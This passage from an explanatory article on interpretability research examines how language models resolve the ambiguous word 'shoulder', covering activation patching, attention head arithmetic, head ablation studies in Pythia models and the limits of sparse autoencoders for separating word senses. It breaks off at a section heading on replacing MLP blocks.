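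Copying the complete values of neurons 1 and 2 exposes the problem, because the result is (1, 0, -1) and D stays at -1. Another test is to drop the part of the direction that the model doesn't use, here neuron 1, and patch along the rest. This patch has no effect because neuron 2 is inactive in both sentences.

This can occur in real models too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a case from the task with John and Mary in which patching one direction in an MLP block reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the whole block had a small effect the other way, -8% on the same scale. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues have replied that such effects can still be meaningful. But for "shoulder" the aim is to find the route the model normally takes, and an effect that exists only under the patch doesn't reveal it. A larger effect from one direction than from the whole vector is a warning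 sign but not proof of a problem, because a direction that passed the 2023 study's checks also had a larger effect than the whole vector.

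## Which attention heads bring the clue to the word?

Patching can show that a model uses the vector at "shoulder", but not how the clue got into it. At least one attention head must have brought the clue there directly from "painful", the word before. Finding out which heads do this is hard because even a mid-sized model has hundreds of them.

### One head at "shoulder"

An attention head has four matrices of trained weights. Three of them turn the vector x(j) at each position into a query, a key and a value:

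q(j) = W_Q x(j), k(j) = W_K x(j), v(j) = W_V x(j).

The head then gives each position from one to five a score by comparing its key with the query at "shoulder":

s(5, j) = q(5) · k(j) / √d,

where d is the number of entries in a query. (Longer lists tend to give larger dot products, and dividing by √d corrects for this.) The softmax, the same function that gives the model's output probabilities, turns these scores into shares:

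a(5, j) = exp(s(5, j)) / Σ exp(s(5, m)), with the sum over m = 1 to 5.

Finally, the head adds up the values in these proportions, multiplies the sum by its fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at "shoulder":

W_O Σ a(5, j) v(j).

With made-up scores, the shares come out as follows.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 0 | 1.00 | 0.036 |
| checked | 0 | 1.00 | 0.036 |
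| the | 1 | 2.72 | 0.099 |
| painful | 3 | 20.09 | 0.730 |
| shoulder | 1 | 2.72 | 0.099 |

"Painful" has a score only two points higher than "the", but the exponential makes its share of the attention about seven times as large. If all five scores were equal, each token would get a share of 0.2.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that where a head attends is separate from what it copies. W_Q and W_K determine the share of attention each position gets, while W_V and W_O determine what the head copies. (The product W_O W_V is the matrix M in the earlier, shorter formula.) Two heads could both put 0.73 of their attention on "painful", and one might copy the fact that the word concerns the body while the other copies only the fact that it is an adjective.

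A word can also receive a large share of the attention and contribute little. Suppose W_O v(j) has a length of 0.1 for "painful" and 2 for "the". "Painful" then contributes a vector of length 0.07 and "the" one of length 0.20, although "painful" has seven times the share. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in BERT. Commas, full stops and the markers that separate passages received large shares but contributed little, because the vectors that the heads copied from them were short. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, so in a real head the vector for "the" would probably be short.

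Early research on ambiguous words shows another way to misread attention. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, studied systems that translate German into English, where "Schlange" can mean a snake or a queue. When their transformer translated an ambiguous noun, it put 0.74 of its attention on the noun itself, compared with 0.69 for nouns in general, although they had expected it to attend more to the context for ambiguous nouns. They concluded that the part of the system that reads the German sentence had already added the context to the noun's vector.

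That part of a transformer also works by attention, but Tang and colleagues measured only the attention from the English words to the German ones. In each layer they took the highest share among eight heads, so a head that attended to the context could go unnoticed if another head in the same layer attended to the noun.

### Distances that match human judgement

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) describes the most detailed search for heads that carry the clue to an ambiguous word. It used 504 pairs of sentences covering 84 ambiguous nouns. One pair was "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". The clue always came directly before the noun, as in the pain and road sentences. People had rated how related the noun's two uses were, from 1 (totally unrelated) to 5 (the same sense).

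Rivière and Trott tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million (14M) to 12 billion (12B) weights and were all trained on the same texts. For each pair, they computed the cosine distance between the two vectors at the noun. They then measured how much of the variance in the human ratings these distances explained (R²), using each model's best layer. The smallest model reached 0.15, the 410M model 0.524 and the 6.9B model 0.598. The 12B model did slightly worse than the 6.9B one, at about 0.57. The corresponding figure for people, based on how well they agreed with each other, was 0.64.

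R², like a probe's accuracy, can be high even when the noun's vector only contains a copy of the clue, because clues for the same sense, such as "painful" and "bruised", tend to be similar. Comparing this R² with the R² from the distances between the clue words would show how much the noun's vector adds to the clue.

### When the skill appears

Pythia's developers published copies of each model from many points in training, so Rivière and Trott could follow how R² changed during training. It rose sharply at steps 1,000 and 2,000 out of 143,000, after the models had processed 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. The 14M model was close to its final score by step 2,000, while the larger models kept improving. The rise may be less abrupt than it looks, because there are no saved copies between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000.

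To find candidate heads, they measured the share of the noun's attention that went to the clue in each head, and looked for heads where this share rose together with R². In the 14M model, it did in two of the four heads in layer 3. The second, written (3,2), ended with an average share of 0.76, close to the invented 0.73.

These heads' attention and R² rose together during training, which is weak evidence that the heads cause the improvement. The attention of the best-matching heads explained up to 77% of the variation in R². But in the 14M model, the logarithm of the training step explained about 85%, so a head's attention predicted R² no better than the length of training did.

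Many other things change in the same period. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous word in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine training runs per size that differed only in random choices such as the starting weights. These heads emerged between steps 512 and 2,000 in all four sizes, somewhat earlier in the larger models. The layer in which they appeared varied much more than the timing. Rivière and Trott also found that the head attending most to the clue was in layer 3 in about half of the 14M runs and in layer 4 in the other half. So "layer 3, head 2" describes a head in one trained model, and another model of the same size trained on the same data may use a different head.

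### Three tests of the candidate heads

A head that always attends to the preceding word would score very well on "marinated lamb" even if it played no part in resolving ambiguity, so Rivière and Trott ran three more tests.

The first test compared each head's attention to the clue with its attention to preceding words in general. Both candidate heads in the 14M model attended more strongly to the clue at some stage of training, but only head (3,2) still did by the end. In the 410M model, 11 of 384 heads passed the test.

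The second moved the clue further away, as in "friendly sort of lamb". In the 14M model, only (3,1) still attended to "friendly", while (3,2) switched to "of". Several heads in the 410M model kept attending to the clue, including (1,7), (1,14), (6,4) and (24,8).

Head (3,2) might still bring the clue to "lamb" in such a sentence. If a head in layer 1 or 2 has already copied "friendly" into the vector at "of", head (3,2) can copy it from there to "lamb" by attending to "of". We can't rule this out from the attention shares alone.

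The third test changed the kind of word that gives the clue. In "He swung the bat", the verb "swung" settles the sense of "bat", and in "The pond was drained", the noun "pond" settles the sense of "drained". In the 14M model, mostly different heads attended to these clues, many of them in layer 6, and the heads for verb clues were almost entirely different from the heads for noun clues. In the 410M model, (1,7), (1,14), (4,7) and (6,10) attended to both kinds.

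This test also changes the distance, because another word stands between "swung" and "bat". Head (3,2) may have failed only because of the distance. Head (3,1) had already worked across a greater distance in "friendly sort of lamb", so its failure is stronger evidence that the kind of word matters.

So no head in the 14M model passed all three tests. In the 410M model, (1,14) is the only head that Rivière and Trott name as an example for all three. They suggest that a larger model has room for heads with a more general function.

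### What happens without these heads

Rivière and Trott then ablated the chosen heads, either by setting W_Q and W_K to zero or by returning them to their values at the first training step, and measured R² again. As a control, they did the same to heads in the same layer that showed less sign of attending to clues.

In the 14M model, zeroing the candidates lowered R² by 0.03 more than zeroing the controls, averaged over training, which is a large loss for a model whose final R² is 0.15. Returning the candidates' matrices to their early values lowered R² by 0.05 more than doing the same to the controls. Head (3,1) mattered more early in training and head (3,2) later, a shift the paper calls "passing the baton".

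In the 410M model, the candidates were the six heads with the best combined score for attention and robustness. The extra loss from ablating them was only 0.001, averaged over all layers. In layer 24, where the model's R² was highest, ablating the candidates did no more damage than ablating the controls, except at training step 1,000.

Zeroing W_Q and W_K is a mild intervention. It makes all the scores equal (unless the model adds constants to its queries and keys), so the head spreads its attention evenly. In the worked example, the share on "painful" would fall from 0.73 to 0.2, leaving more than a quarter of the original signal. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted text, imposes the same even spread directly.

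The choice of controls may also exaggerate the difference. If a head already spreads its attention widely, making that attention even changes little. A fairer control would be a head that concentrates just as strongly on something other than the clue, such as the first word of the sentence.

### Why the larger model hardly suffered

One explanation is that several heads bring the clue to the noun, so losing one of them may make no difference. Rivière and Trott discuss the result as the removal of one head out of 384, compared with one out of 24 in the 14M model, so they apparently ablated the six heads one at a time. They also left some good candidates in place in the 410M model. All six ablated heads were in the first six layers, but (23,8) and (24,8) had each passed one of the attention tests. If these late heads bring the clue to the noun again, R² in layer 24 would hardly change even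 if the early heads had failed completely.

Another possibility is repair, as in *The Hydra Effect*, in which later components change their output because something is missing. This differs from redundancy, where the other heads carry the clue anyway. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured repair in Pythia-1B, a larger model of the same series, on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model partly made up for the loss of the head.

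These may also have been the wrong heads. The combined score was higher for heads that attended to many kinds of clue, but the ablation tested only sentences like "marinated lamb". Rivière and Trott acknowledge that the most versatile heads need not be the ones that matter most for those sentences. A head's attention pattern is also an unreliable guide to its importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which some heads with clear patterns were dispensable and some with obscure patterns were critical.

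Finally, the heads may have mattered once and lost their role later in training. The exception at step 1,000 fits this idea, though it is only one of 20 saved copies.

The following experiments on the 410M model could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Ablate all the heads that attend from the noun to the clue, first separately and then together | The joint loss is much larger than the separate losses added up |
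| Later repair | Ablate one head and hold the outputs of later heads at their normal values | A loss appears that was not there before |
| Wrong heads | Block attention from the noun to the clue in every head except the six candidates | R² drops sharply, because the six can't do the work alone |
| Lost role | Repeat the ablations throughout training with more saved copies | The loss is large early on and then shrinks |

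We can learn more by finding how few heads are enough to preserve the clue than by blocking the attention from "shoulder" to "painful" in every head. We already know that blocking every head would remove the clue, because it has no other route to "shoulder".

Forcing a head to attend to the wrong word is a stronger test than spreading its attention evenly. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) applies this test to four of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, chosen because they attend from a verb to its subject. In "The flower by the bed is", the next word could be "blooming", which fits the flower, or "made", which fits the bed. The researchers forced all four heads to attend from "is" only to "bed".

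Timkey and Linzen placed the model's preference on a scale where 1 matches a sentence about the flower alone and 0 matches one about the bed alone. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the flower. Four random heads had a larger effect than the chosen ones in 12% of the simulations, too often to be clear evidence that the chosen heads are special. On another measure, covering all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%. Timkey and Linzen suggest two possible explanations, redundancy or a role that the heads lost during training. They could not test the second because no copies of GPT-2 from during its training are public, and they recommend Pythia for that test.

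One could apply the same method to "shoulder" by taking the prompt "After a painful delay he checked the gravel shoulder, which is part of the" and forcing the candidate heads at "shoulder" to attend to "painful" instead of "gravel". If those heads determine the sense, the model's score for "body" as the next word should rise. This would also test the prediction, whereas R² concerns only the vectors at the ambiguous word.

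### Clues from another sentence

Research on larger models has mostly tested whole layers. Scott and colleagues ran patching experiments on models with up to 32 billion weights, but they replaced the entire vector at a word, so their results can't show which heads contributed to it.

In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) intervened on attention in Google's Gemma-2 9B. Their prompts gave a clue ("I am holding a fishing rod"), then an ambiguous word ("I see a bank") and then a question ("Is it a geographical feature?"). They added unrelated sentences to make the task harder. Then they blocked all other words from attending to the clue, five layers at a time. This lowered accuracy only when the blocked layers were in about the first half of the network, so the needed information had already moved from the clue to other words by the middle layers.

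They blocked every head at once, for the words of the question as well as for "bank", so the result does not show that the clue went to "bank" first. In a second experiment, which is more informative on this point, they copied the vector at "bank" from a prompt without the unrelated sentences into the harder prompt, and the model answered more questions correctly. They counted a case as solved if the copy worked in any layer they tried, which inflates the gain, but random changes to the vector helped much less even with many attempts.

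Lepori and colleagues attribute the model's errors to the clue reaching "bank" too late, after the words of the question have taken information from it in the middle layers. Copying the vector at "bank" from a later layer back into an earlier one also improved the answers, which supports this explanation. For "painful shoulder", the clue should arrive in time more easily, since most of the candidate heads in the 410M model are in layers 1 to 4.

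A head that connects a noun with the adjective before it would not help with the fishing rod, which is in a different sentence from the ambiguous word. Gemma must have other ways to bring a clue to an ambiguous word, and the experiments in Pythia do not cover them.

### Ambiguous nouns or any noun?

Rivière and Trott leave open whether the heads they identify serve ambiguous words in particular. The same heads might attend from "pork" to "marinated" just as they do from "lamb", although "pork" has only one relevant meaning. Connecting any noun with its adjective should help a language model predict the next word, because the adjective affects what is likely to come next whether or not the noun is ambiguous.

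Some of their own evidence suggests this. They also measured how strongly the 14M models preferred normal word order ("wooden beam") to the reverse ("beam wooden"). This preference rose at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, and tracked R² better than the training step did. Heads with a grammatical function are also common in other models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that researchers in 2019 found heads in BERT that connect verbs with their objects and nouns with determiners such as "the".

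A head specialised for ambiguous nouns is still possible. The query at "shoulder" depends on the vector for that word, so training could in principle give ambiguous nouns queries that match adjectives especially well. One could test this by comparing "painful shoulder" with "painful elbow" in many sentences, along with other pairs of ambiguous and unambiguous nouns. A specialised head should put a larger share of its attention on the adjective when the noun is ambiguous, and ablating it should harm the model's predictions more after those nouns.

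If the shares and the damage are the same for both kinds of noun, the head only moves information about the adjective to the noun. The model would then have to use "painful" to work out that "shoulder" means a body part elsewhere, most likely in the MLP blocks.

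## Can a sparse autoencoder find a separate feature for each sense?

If attention heads copy information about "painful" to "shoulder" and an MLP block combines the two, the vector at "shoulder" should encode which word it is, that it is a noun, a trace of "painful" and perhaps the sense. A probe can detect any of these, but only if a researcher has thought to look for it and labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to break the vector into features without labels. Ideally, one feature would be active for the painful shoulder and a different one for the gravel shoulder.

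### Rewriting a vector as a short list

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Let x be the residual stream at "shoulder" after some layer. The encoder turns it into a much longer list of numbers,

f = ReLU(W_enc (x - b_dec) + b_enc),

and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x,

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each of length one. They form the SAE's dictionary, and fᵢ is the activation of entry i. The approximation is therefore a constant vector plus f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ..., and the ReLU allows fᵢ to be exactly zero for most entries on any given input.

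Training adjusts both matrices and both constant vectors on activations from a large amount of text, to minimise

loss = |x - x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that trains the SAE to use few entries at once. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction. The researcher chooses the number of entries, usually as a multiple of the stream's width. For GPT-2, whose stream has a width of 768, a multiple of 32 gives 24,576 entries.

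The three overlapping vectors for "body", "road" and "music" show why the penalty helps. If only one of the three features is active at a time, a dictionary with entries v₁, v₂ and v₃ can reproduce each vector exactly with one entry at activation 1. A dictionary with four entries along the axes, (1, 0), (-1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, -1), can also reproduce all three exactly, but "road", at (-1/2, √3/2), needs two entries with activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and so does "music". The average total activation over the three vectors is 1 with the first dictionary and 1.24 with the second, so training favours the first.

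No other dictionary can bring the penalty below 1, because combining unit-length directions with positive activations can't give a vector longer than the sum of those activations. The penalty therefore pushes the dictionary towards the model's own features, even though the model has more features than dimensions.

The penalty also makes activations too small. If only "body" is active and λ is 0.1, the loss for activation a is (1 - a)² + 0.1a, which is smallest at 0.95 instead of 1. In general, the penalty lowers an isolated activation by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 disappears. TopK, a common variant, avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations. JumpReLU leaves an activation unchanged if it exceeds a trained threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

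### From an entry to a label

The entries have no labels after training, so researchers usually collect the passages in which an entry is most active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. They can also multiply the entry's direction by the model's output matrix, as in the logit lens, to list the tokens whose scores the entry raises.

To test a label, one changes the entry's activation from a to a' while the model is running:

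x' = x + (a' - a) dᵢ.

Adding only the change in the edited SAE entries to the model's vector leaves the rest of the vector alone, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. At "shoulder" in the road sentence, one could turn off a supposed road entry and set a supposed body entry to the strength it has in the pain sentence. If the labels are right and the model uses this position, the probability of "body" relative to "road" should rise after the final "the". Changes of the same size along unrelated entries should have little effect.

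### The entries for "shoulder"

Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE entries with automatic labels, has an entry at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small with two labels, one for shoulders as body parts and one for occurrences of the word "shoulder". The entry appears to come from a set of SAEs trained by Joseph Bloom. Layer 0 in that set is the vector before any attention, as shown by the configuration of Neuronpedia's separate entry for "shoulders". GPT-2 has not yet used the clue at that point, so the entry can only stand for the word itself.

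An entry at layer 5 has similar labels, "references to the shoulder" and one about body parts. Neuronpedia lists texts that activate it, including these:

| What the text is about | Activation |
|---|---|
| A shoulder button on a game controller | 47.5 |
| An officer shot in the shoulder | 46.9 |
| Pork shoulder | 42.5 |
| A vehicle parked on the road shoulder | 41.6 |
| Surgery on a left shoulder | 37.1 |
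| Something that is a lot for an actor "to shoulder" | 36.2 |
| An injured left shoulder | 34.7 |
| A community carried "on your shoulders" | 24.1 |
| A football partnership that continues to "smoulder" | 13.4 |

The road shoulder activates this entry more than two real injuries do, even though "road" comes immediately before "shoulder" and GPT-2 could have used it to identify the sense. The entry evidently responds to the word itself, and to some extent its spelling. Its label is probably about body parts because most shoulders in ordinary text belong to bodies.

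Neuronpedia's entry for another feature, at layer 9, has two descriptions. GPT-3.5 described the feature as referring to the human body part, and GPT-4o-mini as referring to the term "shoulder". These labels don't settle whether the feature responds only to the body-part sense or to the word in its other senses too.

Neuronpedia labels a feature at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B as being about the shoulder as a body part. The feature's direction makes "bone", "/back", "/head" and "/arm" more likely, which is consistent with the label. But the GPT-2 feature at layer 5 also makes "bone" and "blades" more likely, and it is active on road shoulders, so these tokens don't show whether the Llama feature is more selective. Finding out would require running sentences about both kinds of shoulder through the model.

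Translations are better but still weak evidence that a feature represents the body part, because many languages use a different word for the edge of a road. One feature on Neuronpedia raises the scores of German "Schulter", Spanish "hombro" and Portuguese "ombro" along with "shoulder", while the usual German word for the edge of a road is "Seitenstreifen". The evidence is weak because the English word mostly means the body part, so a feature for the word in any sense might well have a similar direction.

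A web search for a road-shoulder entry turns up one labelled "side of the road or shoulder", but Neuronpedia lists it under a transcoder, a related network that imitates an MLP block instead of reconstructing a vector. Of the tokens it raises most, only "Highways" clearly fits the label. The nearest SAE entries concern traffic. Neuronpedia lists one about traffic lanes, in the same Llama series as the layer 19 entry, that raises "curb", "shoulder", "median" and "lane", and a similar one at layer 31. Both probably help Llama predict that "shoulder" may come next in a text about roads, which is different from recognising the road sense once the word has appeared.

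A web search can easily miss SAE features, so one for the road sense of "shoulder" may exist. Even without one, an SAE could separate the senses by combining a feature for the word with a feature for roads.

### One entry per sense, or a word plus a sense?

Suppose the vector at "shoulder" is the sum of a part w for the word and a part for the sense, which is b in the pain sentence and r in the road sentence. Let w, b and r be perpendicular to each other and have length one. A dictionary could contain w, b and r, in which case each sentence would activate two entries, with activations adding up to 2. Or it could contain the merged directions (w + b)/√2 and (w + r)/√2, in which case each sentence would activate one entry, with activation √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reproduce the vectors exactly, but the merged one has the lower penalty.

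On the other hand, b may also be useful at "elbow" and "knee". If each of a thousand words could occur in either of two senses, b and r, a dictionary would need 1,002 entries to represent the words and senses separately, but 2,000 to represent each combination of word and sense. A dictionary of limited size cannot give every combination its own entry. Whether "shoulder" gets one entry for each sense therefore depends partly on λ and the dictionary's size, not only on how the language model represents the word.

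This affects how one scores an SAE. The table below uses the same invented example, but with the word's part at 1.2, slightly stronger than the sense's part.

| Dictionary | Active in the pain sentence | Active in the road sentence | Strongest entry | Entries that don't distinguish the senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and sense separate | "shoulder" 1.2, "body" 1 | "shoulder" 1.2, "road" 1 | same | 1 of 3 |
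| One entry per sense | "body shoulder" 1.6 | "road shoulder" 1.6 | different | 0 of 2 |
| Word only | "shoulder" 1.2 | "shoulder" 1.2 | same | 1 of 1 |

The senses are easy to tell apart in the first two dictionaries but impossible in the last. However, a test that compares only the strongest entries would give the same result for the first dictionary and the last.

### Does the strongest entry change with the sense?

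Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used a test of this kind. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" for the place where astronauts walk and "space" for a gap between teeth. The word had the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. They put each sentence into a fixed template with the target word, ran GPT-2 Small on it and recorded the SAE's strongest entry at that word. A pair counted as correct if the strongest entries matched when the word's meanings matched, or differed when the meanings differed. Guessing would score 50%.

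These are the accuracies, in per cent, for dictionaries of different sizes:

| Entries as a multiple of GPT-2's width | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 60.1 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Layer 6 | 49.8 | 62.0 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 66.9 |

Minegishi and colleagues conclude that accuracy levels off at about 64 times the width. But the later drop at layer 4 is only about ten pairs, and accuracy at layer 6 was still rising at 128 times.

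They also tested SAEs published by other researchers. One from Bloom's GPT-2 set scored 66%. Its strongest entry was the same in 94% of same-meaning pairs but differed in only 38% of different-meaning pairs. The layer 5 entry for "shoulder", which is active on bodies, pork and roads, therefore looks fairly typical. SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B scored 51% and 52%, hardly better than guessing.

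The test considers only one entry per sentence, so these scores may understate how well the SAEs separate senses. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest entry may reflect something other than meaning. In one of their examples, the strongest entry for "ball" in the sense of a dance raises "oons", "oon" and "park". These are probably the endings of "balloons", "balloon" and "ballpark", although the researchers connect "park" with a social gathering. The entries for "space" fit its senses better, raising "flight" and "gravity" in one context and "Layout" and "vacated" in the other.

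By default, they trained their own SAEs on text from the dataset that supplied the test pairs, and they don't describe holding out the test sentences. Some entries could therefore have adapted to those sentences. With SAEs trained on general web text, more same-meaning pairs shared a strongest entry, but a shared entry was a less reliable sign of shared meaning. Such adaptation probably didn't produce the main result, though, because Bloom's SAE was trained on web text and did about as well as their best one.

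### ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

Minegishi and colleagues ranked ReLU ahead of JumpReLU and TopK, which is surprising because researchers developed both variants to improve on it. (One figure caption in the paper puts JumpReLU first, but the tables agree with the main text.) The ranking uses F1,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same strongest entry, and precision is the share of pairs with the same strongest entry that have the same meaning. ReLU scored 0.76 at layer 4, JumpReLU 0.66 to 0.67 and TopK 0.62 to 0.66.

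An SAE with the same strongest entry for every sentence would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67 even though it doesn't separate the senses at all. JumpReLU had a recall of 0.98 to 0.995 and a precision of 0.50, so it was doing almost exactly this. TopK's best precision and recall at layer 4 imply an accuracy of about 67%, which matches the best ReLU score in the table above, but the same setting fell to about 52% at layer 6.

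The ReLU figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. An F1 of 0.76 and the reported recall of 0.90 imply an accuracy of about 72%, but the comparison of dictionary sizes gives 65.9% for what appear to be the same settings.

The SAEs also differed in sparsity. On average, 531 entries were active with ReLU and 729 to 831 with JumpReLU, while the TopK settings allowed at most 96, 192 or 384. JumpReLU therefore used about as many active entries as there were numbers in the original vector (768), so this comparison is a poor guide to how it would perform at a more usual level of sparsity.

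From about layer 6, different-meaning pairs more often had different strongest entries, and attention outputs did better on this measure than MLP outputs. Minegishi and colleagues take this as evidence that deeper layers and attention separate meanings. However, they point out that an SAE that activated entries at random would score almost 100% on this measure. At least part of the apparent separation is inconsistency, because the strongest entry also changed more often when the meaning stayed the same. The ReLU SAE's recall fell from 0.90 at layer 4 to 0.81 at layer 6.

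### Counting the entries that ignore the sense

Ait Hou and Hwa reached a more pessimistic conclusion by looking at all the active entries. For each word in their SemCor sentences, they counted the SAE entries that were active in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense. They called an entry sense-blind if it was active for both senses and met the same threshold as their sense-blind neurons. Between 18 and 32% of these entries were sense-blind in GPT-2, depending on the layer, and between 19 and 36% in Pythia-410M.

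A dictionary four times as large barely changed the blind share. In GPT-2, increasing the dictionary from 32,000 entries to 128,000 changed the share from 31.7% to 32.6% at layer 0, from 17.7% to 22.4% at layer 8, and from 28.9% to 25.9% at layer 11. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that SAEs don't solve the problem of neurons that respond to the word instead of its meaning.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because some entries should not distinguish between the senses. An entry for nouns and an entry for the word "shoulder" should both be active for either sense. In the invented dictionary with separate entries for "shoulder", "body" and "road", a third of the entries are blind to the difference, even though the dictionary separates the senses perfectly. Adding entries would not necessarily lower that share, because the larger dictionary would still have to represent the word and its part of speech.

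Ait Hou and Hwa's most striking example is entry 5132 at layer 8 of GPT-2, which is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". They say that it encodes word form, but it is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't identify any particular word. It more likely represents something general, such as a grammatical property. Its automatic label, about intensifying words for sound or scale, is clearly wrong. That is a good reason to distrust labels, but we can learn little about senses from it.

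Entries that aren't blind may still not separate the senses, because with so few sentences noise alone can push one past the threshold, as it can with a neuron.

So the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Minegishi and colleagues measured whether the strongest entry changed, while Ait Hou and Hwa measured how many entries stayed the same. The same SAE can easily do well on one measure and badly on the other. The studies also used different SAEs and different text. Ait Hou and Hwa recorded activations at the word inside its original sentence, where the clue may come after the word. Minegishi and colleagues' template apparently repeats the word after the sentence, so GPT-2 would already have processed every clue. A fairer test of either SAE would train a probe on all the active entries together and compare it with a probe on the original vector.

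### Splitting and absorption

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that a larger dictionary often replaces one entry with several narrower ones, which they called feature splitting. This would help with "shoulder" if its entry split into a body sense and a road sense. But the penalty favors the splits that are useful most often. If, hypothetically, 49 out of 50 uses of "shoulder" in the training text referred to the body, a merged entry for the body sense would reduce the total penalty by 49 times as much as one for the road sense. The dictionary might well get entries for shoulder injuries and for people standing shoulder to shoulder before it gets one for the edge of a road, which could be why a road entry is hard to find.

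Splitting can also make the more general entries miss cases they should detect. David Chanin and colleagues described this in 2024 as feature absorption. An entry that seemed to detect words beginning with "s" was inactive on "short", because a narrower entry for "short" already included that information. The arithmetic is the same as before. If the dictionary has an entry p for body parts and a merged entry (p + w)/√2 for "shoulder", representing a painful shoulder with the merged entry alone gives a lower sparsity penalty. The entry for body parts would then be active on "painful elbow" and inactive on "painful shoulder", and someone using it as a detector would conclude that the model doesn't represent a shoulder as a body part.

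Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not solve the problem of absorption. In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka SAEs, which train a small dictionary inside a larger one and require the small one to reconstruct the vector by itself. Its general entries then have to work without narrower ones to fill their gaps. This reduced absorption but made reconstruction somewhat less accurate. For word senses, Ait Hou and Hwa suggest adding a penalty on entries that encode word identity, but they haven't tested it. The penalty could do harm, because a model needs to represent which word it has just processed.

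### Readable entries from a model that learned nothing

An SAE entry can look meaningful without reflecting anything the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. They had Llama-3.1-70B describe 100 entries from each SAE, then use each description to judge whether the tokens marked in new passages were the ones that activate the entry.

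The scores for the trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so even repeats of the same word got unrelated vectors. Scores then fell to about chance. This suggests that descriptions can score well largely because a word starts from the same vector each time it occurs, which is also true in a random model.

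So an entry for the word "shoulder" would not be surprising in a random model. An entry that was active on the gravel and muddy shoulders but not on the painful and dislocated ones would be more impressive, because it would have to respond to different clues in the same way.

Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference between SAEs trained on random models and those trained on real ones. In the trained models, entries from later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, while entries from random models were mostly active on only one or a few. That measure would not help here, since an entry for the road sense of "shoulder" would also be active on a single token. It would be more useful to repeat the tests of Minegishi and colleagues and of Ait Hou and Hwa on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which would show how much of their scores depends on training.

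### Known senses and unknown ones

SAEs have done poorly against simpler tools at detecting distinctions that researchers already know. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on SAE entries with probes on the original activations in 113 classification tasks, including versions with few examples or incorrect labels. The SAE probes did better on some tasks but had no consistent advantage over good ordinary probes. The same year, a team at Google DeepMind found that linear probes on the original activations were better at detecting harmful requests, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

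A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can miss a word's sense because it discards some of the information in the vector. If the sparsity penalty λ is 0.1 and the part of the vector that represents the sense has length 0.04, the SAE drops that part because its length is below λ/2. A linear probe can still read it if the noise in that direction is small. With a few hundred labelled sentences about shoulders, a linear probe is the obvious first choice.

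Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues replied in 2025 that such comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. They argued for using SAEs to discover concepts that nobody has thought to label, and other tools to act on known ones. The texts that activate GPT-2's layer 5 entry illustrate this argument fairly well. A probe trained to choose between body and road would have to classify pork shoulder and the shoulder button on a game controller as one or the other. An SAE isn't given a list of senses, so it could in principle reveal a separate entry for meat or for video games. A probe on new sentences could then check whether the distinction is real.

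By 2026, there were alternatives to SAEs for this job too. Natural language autoencoders also describe activations without researchers specifying what to look for, and Neuronpedia now offers them alongside its SAEs. Researchers could also study the MLP neurons directly, without a second network, as Arora and colleagues did for subject-verb agreement. A fair comparison would run all three methods on the same unlabelled sentences containing "shoulder" and count how many of the word's uses each one separates.

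## Can the whole path from clue to prediction be traced?

Suppose an SAE finds three active features in the pain sentence: one for pain at "painful", one for the body part at "shoulder", and one at the final "the" that raises the score of "body". This list fits several explanations. The pain feature might activate the body-part feature, which then activates the feature that raises "body". Or "painful" might raise "body" directly, while the body-part feature has no effect. To explain the prediction, researchers have to measure how strongly each feature acts on later ones. They use the term "circuit" for a set of connected components that together carry out one function.

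### Replacing the MLP blocks

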